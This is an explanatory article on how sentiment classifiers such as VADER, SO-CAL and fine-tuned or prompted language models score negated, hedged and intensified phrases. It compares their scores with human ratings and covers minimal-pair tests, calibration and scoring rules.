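# How sentiment classifiers respond to single-word and hedged rewrites

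## What a sentiment score is and how small edits test it

Sentiment analysis is the automatic measurement of how positive or negative a text is, and a sentiment classifier is a program that does this. The field began around 2000 with programs that judged customer reviews, and has since spread to public health, government policy and the social sciences. Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) lists the usual outputs: a label (positive, negative or neutral), a star rating, or a number from 0 to 1 for the degree of positivity. Many classifiers return a different number, the probability that the positive label is correct. Either number can serve as the text's sentiment score.

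A simple way to test a classifier is to change only one word or short phrase in a text and score both versions. The change is called a minimal edit, and the two texts form a minimal pair. Mohammad says such pairs are of interest because a system should treat "may be good", "was good" and "was not good" differently, although "may" and "not" have little sentiment of their own. "Not" is a negator, a word that denies what follows. "May" is a hedge, a word that lowers the writer's commitment to the claim. Degree words include intensifiers such as "very", which strengthen a claim, and downtoners such as "fairly", which weaken it. How much the score should change for each depends on what it measures, which varies by type of classifier.

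### Three kinds of classifier

VADER, a widely used word-list classifier, matches a text against a list of scored words and adjusts the result with hand-written rules for context. It returns a compound score between −1 and 1, and the user chooses the cutoffs for each label. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) treats scores from −0.1 to 0.1 as neutral, while *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) counts any score of 0.05 or more as positive. A post that scores 0.07 is therefore neutral in the first study and positive in the second. Word-list classifiers handle context poorly, but anyone can inspect what each word contributed, which *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) describes as their attraction.

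A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained language model such as BERT, which learned general patterns of English from books and Wikipedia. Developers then train the model further on texts with sentiment labels. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes four such public classifiers. Two were trained on SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The third was trained on tweets in three classes, and the fourth on product reviews with one to five stars. All four produce a raw number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

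Even within this group, the score can fail to show a classifier's response to an edit. Chatterjee and Barber get a single number from the star-rating classifier by adding the probabilities of four and five stars. That suits their purpose, but if someone changes "excellent" to "good" and the classifier moves probability from five stars to four, the score stays the same.

The third kind is the prompted model, a general language model that receives its instructions in words. The prompt in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* specifies three possible labels and a fixed format, and the model returns only one label. A user can request a number instead, but the model generates that number as text, and it may not match any probability inside the model.

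*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) describes another method, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities. The researcher compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the model's next word and uses the more probable one as the label, however small both probabilities are. If "positive" has a probability of 0.02 and "negative" 0.01, the label is positive, even though 97% of the probability is on words that don't answer the question. According to the paper, labels chosen from such small probabilities can be effectively random. A flip, meaning a change in the predicted label after an edit, is then poor evidence of how the model handles the edited word.

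### Degree of sentiment and probability of a label

Almost every reader would call the review "The food was decent" positive, but only mildly so. A score for the degree of positivity should be a little above the middle of its scale, while a score for the probability of the positive label may properly be 0.99. Adding a hedge, as in "The food was probably decent," lowers the degree somewhat, but the probability may rightly fall to 0.98 or hardly move, since "positive" is still the better of the two labels. Anyone who reads the probability as a degree will wrongly conclude that the classifier missed the hedge.

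The technical standard for a probability is calibration. In the notation of Chatterjee and Barber, a classifier f is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X),

where X is the text and Y is 1 when the true label is positive and 0 otherwise. In words: of all the reviews that receive 0.70, 70% are in fact positive. The condition does not mention strength of feeling. It also concerns whole collections of texts, so it offers little protection against bad behaviour on single edits. A program that returned 0.5 for every review in a collection that was half positive would meet the condition exactly, and no edit of any kind would move it.

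In practice, people often use the probability as a degree anyway. In *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025) examined the common conversion for classifiers with three labels, in which a text labelled positive with probability p scores +p, a negative one scores −p, and a neutral one scores 0. They call p "a pseudo confidence score", and found that the converted scores bunch at zero and at the two ends of the scale. Arithmetic explains part of this. With three classes, the winning label has a probability of at least one third, so no score can fall between 0 and 0.33 or between −0.33 and 0. An edit that changes a text from barely positive to neutral therefore moves the converted score by at least a third of a point, even if the classifier's probabilities hardly change.

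Converted probabilities still agree with human ratings to some extent. Lyngbaek and colleagues compared sentiment scores with human ratings on 6,300 sentences from hymns, fairy tales, prose and poetry. They used rank correlation, where 1 means that the scores and ratings put the sentences in the same order. The better of two multilingual fine-tuned classifiers reached 0.60, while VADER, which uses a word list, reached 0.49. So a converted probability can rank a large set of texts better than a word list does, but still be a poor measure of how a hedge changes the sentiment of a single sentence.

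### The same change at two starting points

With two labels the conversion from logits to probability takes a simple form. *SOAR* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems that uses a fine-tuned classifier to sort reviews, writes out the softmax for a positive and a negative logit. Only the difference between the two matters. Call that difference z (for a two-label classifier it is convenient to speak of z as the logit), and the probability of the positive label is the logistic function of z:

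p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

At z = 0 the probability is 0.5, and the label changes there. The curve is steepest at that point and flattens towards both ends. Suppose an edit lowers z by exactly 1:

| Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | flips to negative |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | stays positive |
| 5 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.982 | stays positive |

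The internal change is the same in every row and divides the odds of the positive label by e (about 2.72), from 1.65 to 0.61 in the top row and from 148 to 55 in the bottom row. The probability falls by about 0.24 for the first text and by 0.011 for the last, which a display with one decimal place would not show.

A count of flips therefore depends on both how strongly the classifier responds to the edit and how near the chosen texts were to the boundary. Labels are also least reliable for texts near the boundary. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026), which applies a fine-tuned classifier to financial text, found that accuracy rose with the probability of the winning label, and notes that texts with nearly equal probabilities still received a definite label. A researcher who has the probabilities can undo the flattening by computing z = ln(p / (1 − p)) and comparing logits. This makes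 edits to different texts comparable, but the logit still doesn't measure the strength of the sentiment. A logit of 5 means high odds in favour of the positive label, and a clear but mild "decent" may receive it as easily as a rave.

### What an edit should do

Depending on the edit, we expect the score to stay the same, move in a known direction, or change sign. Four rewrites of "The film is good" cover these three cases.

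| Rewrite | Edit | Degree of positivity | Probability of the positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie is good." | synonym | stays | stays |
| "The film is very good." | intensifier | rises | rises, or stays if already near 1 |
| "The film is probably good." | hedge | falls towards neutral | falls a little, or hardly moves |
| "The film is not good." | negation | crosses to the negative side | falls below 0.5 |

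Oversensitivity is a change in the score when the sentiment has not changed for readers, as when replacing "film" with "movie" lowers it. Undersensitivity is a score that stays the same, or moves too little, when the sentiment has changed for readers. The clearest example is a label that stays positive after "not" reverses the sentiment. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) define the same two errors for labels and call them "fickle" and "obstinate". If f(x) is the classifier's label and O(x) is the true one, an edited text x′ exposes fickleness when f(x′) ≠ f(x) while O(x′) = O(x), and obstinacy when f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x). These definitions cover only labels. Judging whether a score has moved too little also requires people's ratings of phrases with and without the modifier.

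*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) built the first two expectations into CheckList, a method for testing language classifiers that later test suites have drawn on. An invariance test makes an edit that should not matter, such as changing a place name, and requires the prediction to stay the same. A directional test makes an edit with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that such tests check whether two outputs are related as expected, not whether either output is correct. Because nobody has to label the texts first, the tests are easy to run on thousands of them.

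The thresholds need care, however. The airline test fails a classifier only if the score rises by more than 0.1. A tweet that starts at 0.95 cannot rise that far, and a classifier whose score does not respond to "You are lame." always passes. The test therefore detects movement in the wrong direction but not undersensitivity. Ribeiro and colleagues also needed a neutral label for classifiers trained on two classes, so they counted any positive probability between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. In logits, that band runs from about −0.69 to 0.69. The text in the worked example, which went from 0.62 to 0.38, stays inside the band, so the edit flips its label under a cut at 0.5 but leaves it neutral under this rule.

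It is harder to know whether an edit changed the sentiment for readers. Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym may change the meaning in context. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", which makes a different claim when "competition" replaces "race". Automatic checks can miss changes in sentiment. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used language models to judge whether edited reviews kept the same strength of opinion, and included some edits designed to alter it. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58% to 68% of those altered reviews on its own. Requiring a second model to agree reduced this to 18% or less. Readers also disagree with each other. For EmoBank, a collection of sentences with ten ratings each, Lyngbaek and colleagues report an agreement of 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sentiment for readers therefore has to be measured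 as an average over several people, and the variation between their ratings can hide small expected shifts.

### Robustness to substitution and to linguistic rules

Engineers usually call a system robust if small changes to its input don't change its output. Language researchers took the idea from work on images, where altering a few pixels should not change a classifier's label from "cat" to "dog". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) argue in *The King is Naked* that this idea fits language badly.

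Their argument starts from the way a neural classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings. Robustness in the borrowed sense requires the same output for every input within a small distance ε of the original. But "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings are often close together. A classifier with a wide enough robustness guarantee would have to give "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad" the same label, which would make it undersensitive. A less demanding version of robustness considers only points that correspond to real words. Both versions cover only replacing or deleting words, so they do not cover inserting "not".

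They instead propose semantic robustness, which starts from a linguistic rule. Such a rule rewrites a text according to some phenomenon of language and yields a set of new texts, each with its own correct label. Their rule for shallow negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", "a bad film" or "it is false that the movie is good". Let p be the classifier's performance on the original material, p′ its performance on the rewritten texts, and τ a small tolerance. The classifier is semantically robust to the rule if the expected value of p′ is at least p − τ. Under this definition, the output can change, and has to where the correct label changes, but the classifier must be right about as often as before.

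In their experiments, a model could have one of the two properties without the other. Small three-layer networks with about 90% accuracy on ordinary SST-2 test sentences scored between 40% and 48% on negated ones, where random guessing would give 50%. Training for robustness in the borrowed sense did not raise these scores above chance. Fully connected networks went from 40% to 39% or 42%, depending on ε, and convolutional networks from 38% to 50% at best. BERT, which also scored 90% on the ordinary test, reached 79% on the negated sentences.

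The figures below 50% warrant some caution because the test sentences came from templates, and at least one template has a debatable label. It produces sentences such as "This horror movie is not very bad" and labels them positive, though many readers would call them neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues accept either answer for a negated negative. On negated sentences that other researchers had collected from existing datasets, the same fully connected networks scored 63% and BERT scored 86%. Accuracy under negation is still lower than ordinary accuracy on this test, but the gap is much narrower for the small networks.

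La Malfa and Kwiatkowska measure performance on sentiment by the share of correct labels. This works for negation, because the label changes, but it is less useful for graded edits. "A very good film" and "a fairly good film" are both positive, so a classifier that gives them identical scores loses no accuracy. To find that fault, one has to compare the two scores directly, using a degree scale or at least the logits, and have some idea from human readers of how far apart the scores should be.

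## How negators, hedges and intensifiers change sentiment: human ratings and scoring rules

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2016), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, collected human sentiment ratings for 1,621 positive and negative English words and 1,586 common phrases that combine one of those words with one or more modifiers, such as "would be very easy" and "did not harm". The 64 modifiers are negators, degree adverbs and modals. Modals are verbs such as "may", "could" and "must" that present a claim as possible, necessary or expected, and several serve as hedges. Subtracting the score for "easy" from the score for "would be very easy" gives the effect of "would be very" on that word.

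### Collecting the ratings

People find it hard to give consistent numbers to thousands of phrases, and they often use only part of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore used best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative. They made 6,414 sets of four from the 3,207 terms and had ten people answer each set. They threw out all answers from anyone who got fewer than 70% of the check questions right. A term's score is

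score = (share of answers that picked it as most positive) − (share that picked it as most negative),

which runs from −1 to 1. "Favor" has a score of 0.653, "did not harm" 0.194 and "severe" −0.833.

Each term appears in about eight sets, so its score averages about 80 answers. One in five answers differed from the majority choice, but the scores were much more consistent. When the researchers split the ten answers to each set into two halves and scored the terms separately from each half, the scores had a correlation of 0.98.

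However, the scores record how often a term ranked above others from the same list, so a different list would give somewhat different scores. The raters also rarely compared a word directly with its modified version, because the 6,414 sets contain about 38,500 pairs of terms, less than 1% of the five million pairs that 3,207 terms can form. Most of the measured differences between a word and its modified version therefore come from comparing each with unrelated terms.

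Kiritchenko and Mohammad decided which score differences were large enough to matter by adapting a concept from research on perception, the least perceptible difference. For a weight or a sound, this is the smallest change that people notice. They grouped pairs of terms by the gap between their scores and calculated how often raters judged the higher-scoring term more positive. This happens about half the time when the gap is close to zero. For gaps of 0.069 or more, they could be 99.9% confident that it happened more than half the time. The threshold applies to raters as a group, and many individuals still choose the other term at a gap of 0.07. With more ratings, the same test could detect a smaller gap.

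### Average effects

In this analysis, a word counts as positive if its score is at least 0.3 and negative if it is −0.3 or lower. The table gives the average change in score when a modifier precedes the word, and the number of phrases whose scores rose or fell by at least 0.069.

| Modifier | Average change, positive words | Rose / fell / neither | Average change, negative words | Rose / fell / neither |
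|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negators | −0.926 | 1 / 264 / 0 | +0.791 | 71 / 0 / 0 |
| Modals | −0.317 | 9 / 231 / 18 | +0.238 | 54 / 8 / 10 |
| Degree adverbs (size of change only) | 0.201 | 106 / 212 / 117 | 0.166 | 42 / 68 / 53 |

Negation had by far the largest effect and almost always shifted sentiment in the same direction. It moved positive words further than negative ones, so "not good" is further from "good" than "not bad" is from "bad". The average shift would move a strongly negative word such as "severe" only to about −0.04, which is neutral. Modals moved both positive and negative words towards the middle of the scale, by about a third as much as negators did.

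Degree adverbs shifted sentiment ratings in both directions, so the table gives only the size of the change. For 117 of the 435 positive phrases (27%), the change was too small to count as perceptible. (The paper's text gives 35%, which does not match its counts.) The raters as a group did not reliably distinguish them from the same words without the adverb, so a classifier that gives both the same score is not undersensitive on these phrases.

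### Differences within each group

The averages hide large differences between modifiers of the same kind. "Will not be" lowered positive words by 1.066 on average, and "never" by only 0.650. Much of the gap comes from the phrase "never better". "Good", "easy" and "better" have similar scores alone (0.556, 0.598 and 0.486), but "never good" scored −0.542, "never easy" −0.112 and "never better" 0.666. Presumably the raters read "never better" as an answer to "How are you?" Kiritchenko and Mohammad's data include only seven positive words with "never", and without "never better" the average drop would be about 0.79, much closer to that of other negators.

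Degree adverbs were even less predictable. "Certainly" raised "important" by about 0.21 but lowered "hope" by about 0.31, possibly because "certainly hope" suggests doubt about the outcome, while "certainly important" just adds emphasis. "Less" lowered positive words by 0.835, nearly as much as a negator, although grammar books and sentiment programs usually class it with "slightly". Among the intensifiers, only "highly" raised positive words consistently and by a clear margin. "Extremely" and "very very" made negative words more negative, also consistently and by a clear margin.

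Given these results, a classifier test can reasonably require the score to fall when "not" precedes "good". Requiring every intensifier to raise the score of every positive word is much riskier, since raters did not always score the intensified phrase higher.

### Which hedges weaken praise most

Among the modals, "would have been" lowered positive words most.

| Modifier | Average change, positive words | Number of phrases |
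|---|---|---|
| would have been | −0.491 | 12 |
| could | −0.390 | 16 |
| might | −0.387 | 14 |
| may | −0.384 | 14 |
| could be | −0.342 | 14 |
| may be | −0.300 | 20 |
| might be | −0.298 | 14 |
| must be | −0.287 | 19 |
| can | −0.208 | 16 |

"Would have been" expresses doubt and usually also implies that the good thing did not happen. "Could", "might" and "may" have almost the same effect. "Must be" lowered the sentiment of positive words about as much as "may be" did, although it expresses much greater confidence, so the shift does not simply follow the writer's stated certainty. Perhaps readers take "it must be good" as a guess by someone who has not tried it.

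Kiritchenko and Mohammad name the hedges "probably", "fairly" and "relatively" among the few degree adverbs that consistently and clearly lowered the scores of positive words, but give no average for each. Hedges also weaken negation. "May not" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.758, about 0.3 less than "will not be".

The raters saw all these phrases without a surrounding sentence, which matters most for hedges. "Would be good" can be a recommendation ("a break would be good") or part of a complaint ("I thought it would be good"), and the raters had to imagine one of these uses or average over both. The modifier also always stood next to its word, so the scores don't cover phrases like "I don't think it's good", where other words separate the two. Comparisons between two modifiers need some care because each average covers a different set of words. Grammar makes this unavoidable,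 since "could" precedes verbs and "could be" mostly precedes adjectives.

### Reversal and fixed shift

Before these ratings existed, most programs handled negation with one of two rules. If s is the score of the word and b is a constant, the rules are

reversal: s becomes −s

fixed shift: s becomes s − b if s is positive, and s + b if s is negative.

A reversal rule flips the sign of a negated word's score, so "not excellent" is as negative as "excellent" is positive. A fixed-shift rule changes the score of every negated word by the same amount, whether the word is weak or strong.

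Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared both rules with their ratings and found that neither fits well. Negation moved strong words further than weak ones, which contradicts the fixed shift, but much less than reversal requires, since a word at 0.8 would have to fall by 1.6. The fixed shift also uses the same b for every word, but in the ratings positive words moved further than negative ones.

A rule could account for both findings, for example by multiplying s by a number between −1 and 0, with a different number for negative words. It would still fail on words with similar scores that respond differently to the same negator. The three "never" phrases show how large this problem is. In this table, the fixed shift uses b = 0.926, the average for all negators on positive words.

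| Phrase | Raters' score | Reversal | Fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| never good | −0.542 | −0.556 | −0.370 |
| never easy | −0.112 | −0.598 | −0.328 |
| never better | 0.666 | −0.486 | −0.440 |

Reversal is almost exactly right for "never good" but wrong by nearly half a point for "never easy". Both rules give "never better" the wrong sign. Kiritchenko and Mohammad picked these phrases because they differ so much, so they exaggerate the typical error. Still, no formula that uses only the word's score can separate them. The researchers conclude that programs that learn the effects from data are more promising than fixed rules.

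### How VADER scores a phrase

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) also took most of the constants in *VADER* from ratings. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to 4, and about 7,500 of these were included in the word list. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

To measure the effect of modifiers, the researchers rewrote 30 tweets in several ways, such as by adding "extremely" to "Another good phone interview", and had 30 people rate the results. Unlike in the phrase ratings, people saw each edit in a full message. Degree words made a message more extreme by 0.293 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.227 to 0.360).

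VADER uses that one average, 0.293, for all its degree words. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* (Hutto, Klein and colleagues), the version for the popular Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, assigns +0.293 to intensifiers such as "very" and "extremely" and −0.293 to downtoners such as "slightly". The sign is sometimes debatable. The code lists "quite" as an intensifier, while *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations* (Strohm and Klinger, 2018) classes it as a downtoner.

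For negation, the code multiplies the value by −0.74. Hutto and Gilbert report measurements for punctuation, capital letters and degree words but none for negation, so it is unclear where this number comes from. The rule agrees with the phrase ratings in that strong words move further than weak ones, but not all the way to the opposite value.

The calculation runs as follows. VADER finds a word from its list and looks up the value. It then checks the word immediately before it. A degree word adds or subtracts 0.293, with the signs swapped if the sentiment word is negative, and a negator multiplies the running value by −0.74. VADER repeats this for the second and third words back, and reduces the effect of a degree word to 95% and 90% of its size at those distances. Finally it adds up the values for the whole text and converts the sum s into the compound score:

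compound = s / √(s² + 15).

For "good", that gives 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 0.44. The table applies the same steps to other short phrases, assuming the modifiers have no values of their own in the word list.

| Phrase | Calculation of s | s | Compound score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.9 | 1.900 | 0.44 |
| very good | 1.9 + 0.293 | 2.193 | 0.49 |
| less good | 1.9 − 0.293 | 1.607 | 0.38 |
| not good | 1.9 × −0.74 | −1.406 | −0.34 |
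| not very good | (1.9 + 0.293) × −0.74 | −1.623 | −0.39 |
| not horrible | −2.5 × −0.74 | 1.850 | 0.43 |
| might be good | 1.9 | 1.900 | 0.44 |

Several of these scores differ clearly from the human ratings. "Less" lowers the score of "good" by only 0.06, although it worked almost like a negator in the phrase ratings. "Not horrible" scores practically the same as "good", but in the human ratings negation moved the average negative word by 0.791, which would leave a very negative word near neutral.

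The conversion also changes how much an edit affects the score. "Very" adds 0.293 to s for any positive word, but it raises the compound score of "okay" by 0.07 and that of "great" by only 0.03. If other sentiment words in the text have already moved s far from zero, adding "very" barely changes the compound score.

### Edits that VADER misses or exaggerates

Hutto and Gilbert write that examining the three words before a sentiment word catches nearly 90% of the cases in which negation flips the sentiment. Their example of a negated sentence is "The food here isn't really all that great." But "isn't" is four words before "great", so the NLTK code, which checks only three, misses the negation. It counts "really" as an intensifier and returns a compound score of 0.66.

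A longer window would not necessarily help. Strohm and Klinger tested how many words after a modifier to treat as modified, and two gave the best results for emotion words in tweets. They also found that downtoners often come after the word they weaken, as in "good, sort of". VADER checks for degree words only before a sentiment word, so it misses these downtoners however close they are.

Another error affects repeated words. To find the position of a word, the NLTK code searches the text from the beginning and takes the first match. In "The food was good, the service was not good," it checks the words before the first "good" both times. Both count as 1.9, and the compound score is 0.70. Deleting "not" doesn't change the score. If the code checked the right position, the sentence would score 0.13. This undersensitivity comes from a programming error, not from VADER's rules for negation.

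Some small edits change the score too much. In "The film is not very good," replacing "very" with "so" moves the score from −0.39 to −0.46. This happens because a rule apparently intended for praise such as "never so good" multiplies the value by 1.25 whenever "so" comes directly before the sentiment word in a longer sentence.

"But" may have the largest effect of any single word. VADER halves the sentiment scores of words before it and raises those of words after it by half, on the assumption that the second part of the sentence dominates. "The food here is great and the service is horrible" scores 0.15, but replacing "and" with "but" lowers the score to −0.49. Readers probably find the second version more negative too, but Hutto and Gilbert give no measurement for the 50% figures.

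VADER still does well on ordinary tweets. Its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average of 20 raters, about as well as individual raters did (0.888). Most of that correlation comes from the word list. Adding Hutto and Gilbert's rules for punctuation, capitals, degree words, "but" and negation to all the word lists and learning methods they compared raised the correlation by an average of 5.2%.

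### How SO-CAL scores a phrase

SO-CAL (Semantic Orientation Calculator) is another word-list classifier. In *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis*, Taboada, Brooke and colleagues (2011) rated about 5,000 adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs by hand on a scale from −5 to 5. "Good" is rated 3, "excellent" 5 and "sleazy" −3.

The program differs from VADER in how it treats degree words. According to Strohm and Klinger, an early scheme gave every positive word 2 points, raised it to 3 with an intensifier, and lowered it to 1 with a downtoner. Taboada and colleagues object that such a scheme treats all intensifiers as equally strong, and that "truly" should add more to "fantastic" than to "okay". They use percentages instead:

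| Degree word | Change in the word's value |
|---|---|
| slightly | −50% |
| somewhat | −30% |
| pretty | −10% |
| really | +15% |
| very | +25% |
| extraordinarily | +50% |
| most | +100% |

"Somewhat sleazy" scores −3 × 0.7 = −2.1. With two degree words, the program starts with the one nearest the adjective, so "really very good" scores 3 × 1.25 × 1.15, or about 4.3. "Very" adds 0.75 to "good" and 1.25 to "excellent", whereas VADER adds 0.293 to both.

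Percentages solve the problem that Taboada and colleagues describe, and they let each word have its own strength. But a given adverb's percentage always works in the same direction, so no percentage for "certainly" can both raise "important" and lower "hope".

SO-CAL handles negation by shifting a word's score 4 points toward the opposite polarity, so "not excellent" scores 5 − 4 = 1. Reversing the sign would instead give −5, the score of "atrocious", but the paper argues that a film that is not excellent may still be decent. "Not terrible" scores −5 + 4 = −1, and "not sleazy" scores −3 + 4 = 1, which the paper describes as damning with faint praise.

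These results seem sensible for strong words, and "not terrible" at −1 is much closer to the ratings than a positive score almost as high as that of "good". The rule works less well for weak words. "Acceptable" scores 1, so "not acceptable" gets −3, while "not good" gets only −1. A fixed shift keeps positive words in their original order, so negating the strongest praise always gives the mildest criticism. In the phrase ratings, negation tended to shift strong words more than weak ones, which works against this order.

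After applying all the modifiers, SO-CAL multiplies every negative value by 1.5. Taboada and colleagues added this step because word-list programs tend to score texts too positively, and they suppose that readers give more weight to negative remarks, which are rarer. The step moves "not good" from −1 to −1.5. Negation therefore shifts a word slightly further when the result falls just below zero than when it stays just above.

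SO-CAL looks for a negator by searching backwards from the sentiment word, skipping words on a list that depends on the sentiment word's part of speech. For adjectives, it skips words such as "a" and "is" and certain basic verbs, but stops at a pronoun. The search has no fixed three-word limit. In "Nobody gives a good performance", it can skip "a" and "gives" to connect "good" with "nobody". In "I don't think it is worth mentioning", however, the search from "worth" stops at "it" before reaching "don't". A version that searches back to the start of the clause would find "don't", but the stricter version seemed to work better overall.

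### "Not very good"

The phrase "not very good" is hard to score because the result depends on what "not" applies to. If a program strengthens "good" first and then reverses the sign, "not very good" scores as more negative than "not good". Taboada and colleagues consider this wrong, since people often use "not very good" as a softer criticism. They describe two solutions. One is to reverse the effect of the intensifier as well, so that "very" subtracts 25%. The other, which SO-CAL uses, is to shift the score by a fixed amount instead of reversing its sign.

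| Method | not good | not very good |
|---|---|---|
| Early scheme with 2 points per word | −2 | −3 |
| VADER, compound score | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| SO-CAL values, simple reversal | −3 | −3.75 |
| SO-CAL values, reversal of both words | −3 | −2.25 |
| SO-CAL values, fixed shift of 4 | −1 | −0.25 |

The methods differ on whether "not" or "not very" makes a positive word more negative, and human ratings show almost no difference. In the study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, "not" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.959 on average and "not very" by 0.961, a difference far smaller than raters could perceive.

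The averages cover 45 words with "not" and only 14 with "not very", so they do not prove that the two are equal for "good". Context may also matter, since "not very good" could be a euphemism for "terrible" in a polite email but may just mean mediocre in a casual review. Still, the default assumption for a test should be a small difference in either direction. By that standard, VADER's drop from −0.34 to −0.39 is a minor fault. SO-CAL's change is larger relative to its scale and removes three quarters of the negative value.

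### "Might be good"

VADER and SO-CAL err in opposite directions on "might be good". VADER lists "mightn't" as a negator, but it treats "might" as neither a negator nor a degree word, so the phrase scores 0.44, the same as "good". VADER also has no rule for "probably" or "fairly", two of the adverbs that consistently lowered the scores of positive words in the phrase ratings.

SO-CAL sets the value of every sentiment word in a clause to zero if the clause contains a marker of irrealis, the linguistic term for wording that presents something as other than fact. Taboada and colleagues call this irrealis blocking. The markers include modals, "if", "any", verbs such as "expect" and "doubt", questions, and quotation marks. "This should have been a great movie" scores zero because of "should".

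The raters' average response lies between those of the two programs. "Might be" lowered the ratings of positive words by 0.298, which would take "good" from 0.556 to about 0.26, roughly half its original rating. Blocking works better for "would have been", whose average shift of 0.491 would leave "good" almost neutral at about 0.07, so a single rule for all modals is bound to be wrong for some of them.

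Taboada and colleagues give two examples with modals in which scoring the sentiment word as zero is wrong. In one, a reviewer thought a film "would be as good as the Grinch" and was disappointed, so they think the score for "good" should be reversed. In the other, a film "could be one of the best of the holiday season", and "best" should keep its positive value. The right score depends on the rest of the sentence, which neither a list of modals nor ratings of isolated phrases can capture.

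SO-CAL normally scores sentiment words in questions and modal clauses as zero, but it keeps a word's value if a definite word such as "this" is close to it. This exception captures some strong opinions, such as the one in a sarcastic question about how someone can get away with selling "this amateurish crap". Ordinary hedges such as "the food might be good" and "the food might be awful" still score zero.

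### Verbs that act like negators

Many verbs reverse or weaken sentiment without any word from the usual lists of negators. "Peter failed to pass the exam" means the same as "Peter did not pass the exam". Similarly, "deny someone a scholarship" is negative although a scholarship is good, and "alleviate" has the opposite effect on "pain". Schulder, Wiegand and colleagues called such words polarity shifters and set out to list the verbs among them in *Towards Bootstrapping a Polarity Shifter Lexicon using Linguistic Features* (2017).

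An annotator found 304 shifters in a random sample of 2,000 English verbs, about 15%. The most complex list of negators for sentiment analysis at the time had only 12 such verbs. To find more without checking every verb by hand, the researchers trained a program on the sample. One of its most useful clues was the word "any", which usually follows a negator ("did not give us any help") but also follows verbs such as "deny" ("denied us any help"). The program proposed 1,043 more verbs, and a manual check confirmed 676 of them, for a total of 980 shifters.

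Schulder and colleagues then tested the list on 2,631 verb phrases from Amazon reviews, such as "lack her usual passion". The task was to decide whether each phrase had a different sentiment from the noun in it. Always answering "no" was right 79.9% of the time, and using the list of 980 verbs raised this to 90.8%. A neural classifier that had learned negation from labelled sentences was right 59.0% of the time, probably because most of these verbs were absent from its training data.

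The test counted a change from positive to either neutral or negative as a shift, so it does not show how far "fail" or "lack" should move a score. These verbs have no ratings comparable to those for "not" and "never".

VADER's negators include "without", "despite" and "seldom" but no verbs like "fail" or "deny". SO-CAL counts "lack" as a negator but gives most other such verbs a negative value. Taboada and colleagues expect that adding up the words' values will usually have much the same effect as negation. This is plausible for "eliminate" with a positive noun, because the two values at least partly cancel. But in "eliminates the pain" both the verb and the noun are negative, so the sum falls when it should rise.

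A list of shifters is not always enough either, because some verbs shift sentiment in only one of their meanings. In an example from Schulder and colleagues, bringing down a tyrant is positive because it removes something bad, but bringing down a curse on a village stays negative because it inflicts something bad.

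## How trained models combine a sentiment word with its modifiers

The simplest classifier that learns from labelled texts gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text to get the logit. Word order makes no difference, so researchers call it a bag-of-words model. It can learn that "good" is positive and "bad" is negative, but no weight for "not" lets it classify both "not good" and "not bad" correctly.

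### Why a sum of word weights fails

In a model that sums a fixed weight for each word, adding "not" changes the logit of every text by the same amount. If the weight of "not" is −2, "not good" is correctly scored 2 points below "good", but "not bad" is also scored 2 points below "bad", when it should be above it. A positive weight would fix "not bad" but place "not good" above "good". Converting the logit to a probability does not help, because the probability rises whenever the logit does. "Very" has the same problem, since it should raise "good" and lower "bad". Hedges do too, since they should move both words towards neutral.

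A model can get these phrases right if it has an extra term for the combination of two words, which statisticians call an interaction. Let s be 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. Then

score = a·s + b·n + d·(s × n),

where the last term is the interaction. Suppose "good" alone scores 0.6 and "bad" −0.6, and "not" has the average effect of negators in the human ratings, −0.926 on a positive word and +0.791 on a negative one. Then a = 0.6, b + d = −0.926 and b − d = 0.791, so b is about −0.07 and d about −0.86. Almost the whole effect of "not" is in the interaction.

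The table compares these scores with those from the best-fitting plain sum, whose weights minimize the total squared error over the four phrases.

| Phrase | Target | Best plain sum | Sum with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| not good | −0.33 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| bad | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.60 |
| not bad | 0.19 | −0.24 | 0.19 |

The plain sum gives both negated phrases the wrong sign. VADER avoids this with a hand-written interaction, its multiplication rule for negators. A model that learns from data can instead treat "not good" as a single item with its own weight, but it then needs enough examples of every such pair. The pair also doesn't occur in "not a particularly good film", where other words separate "not" from "good".

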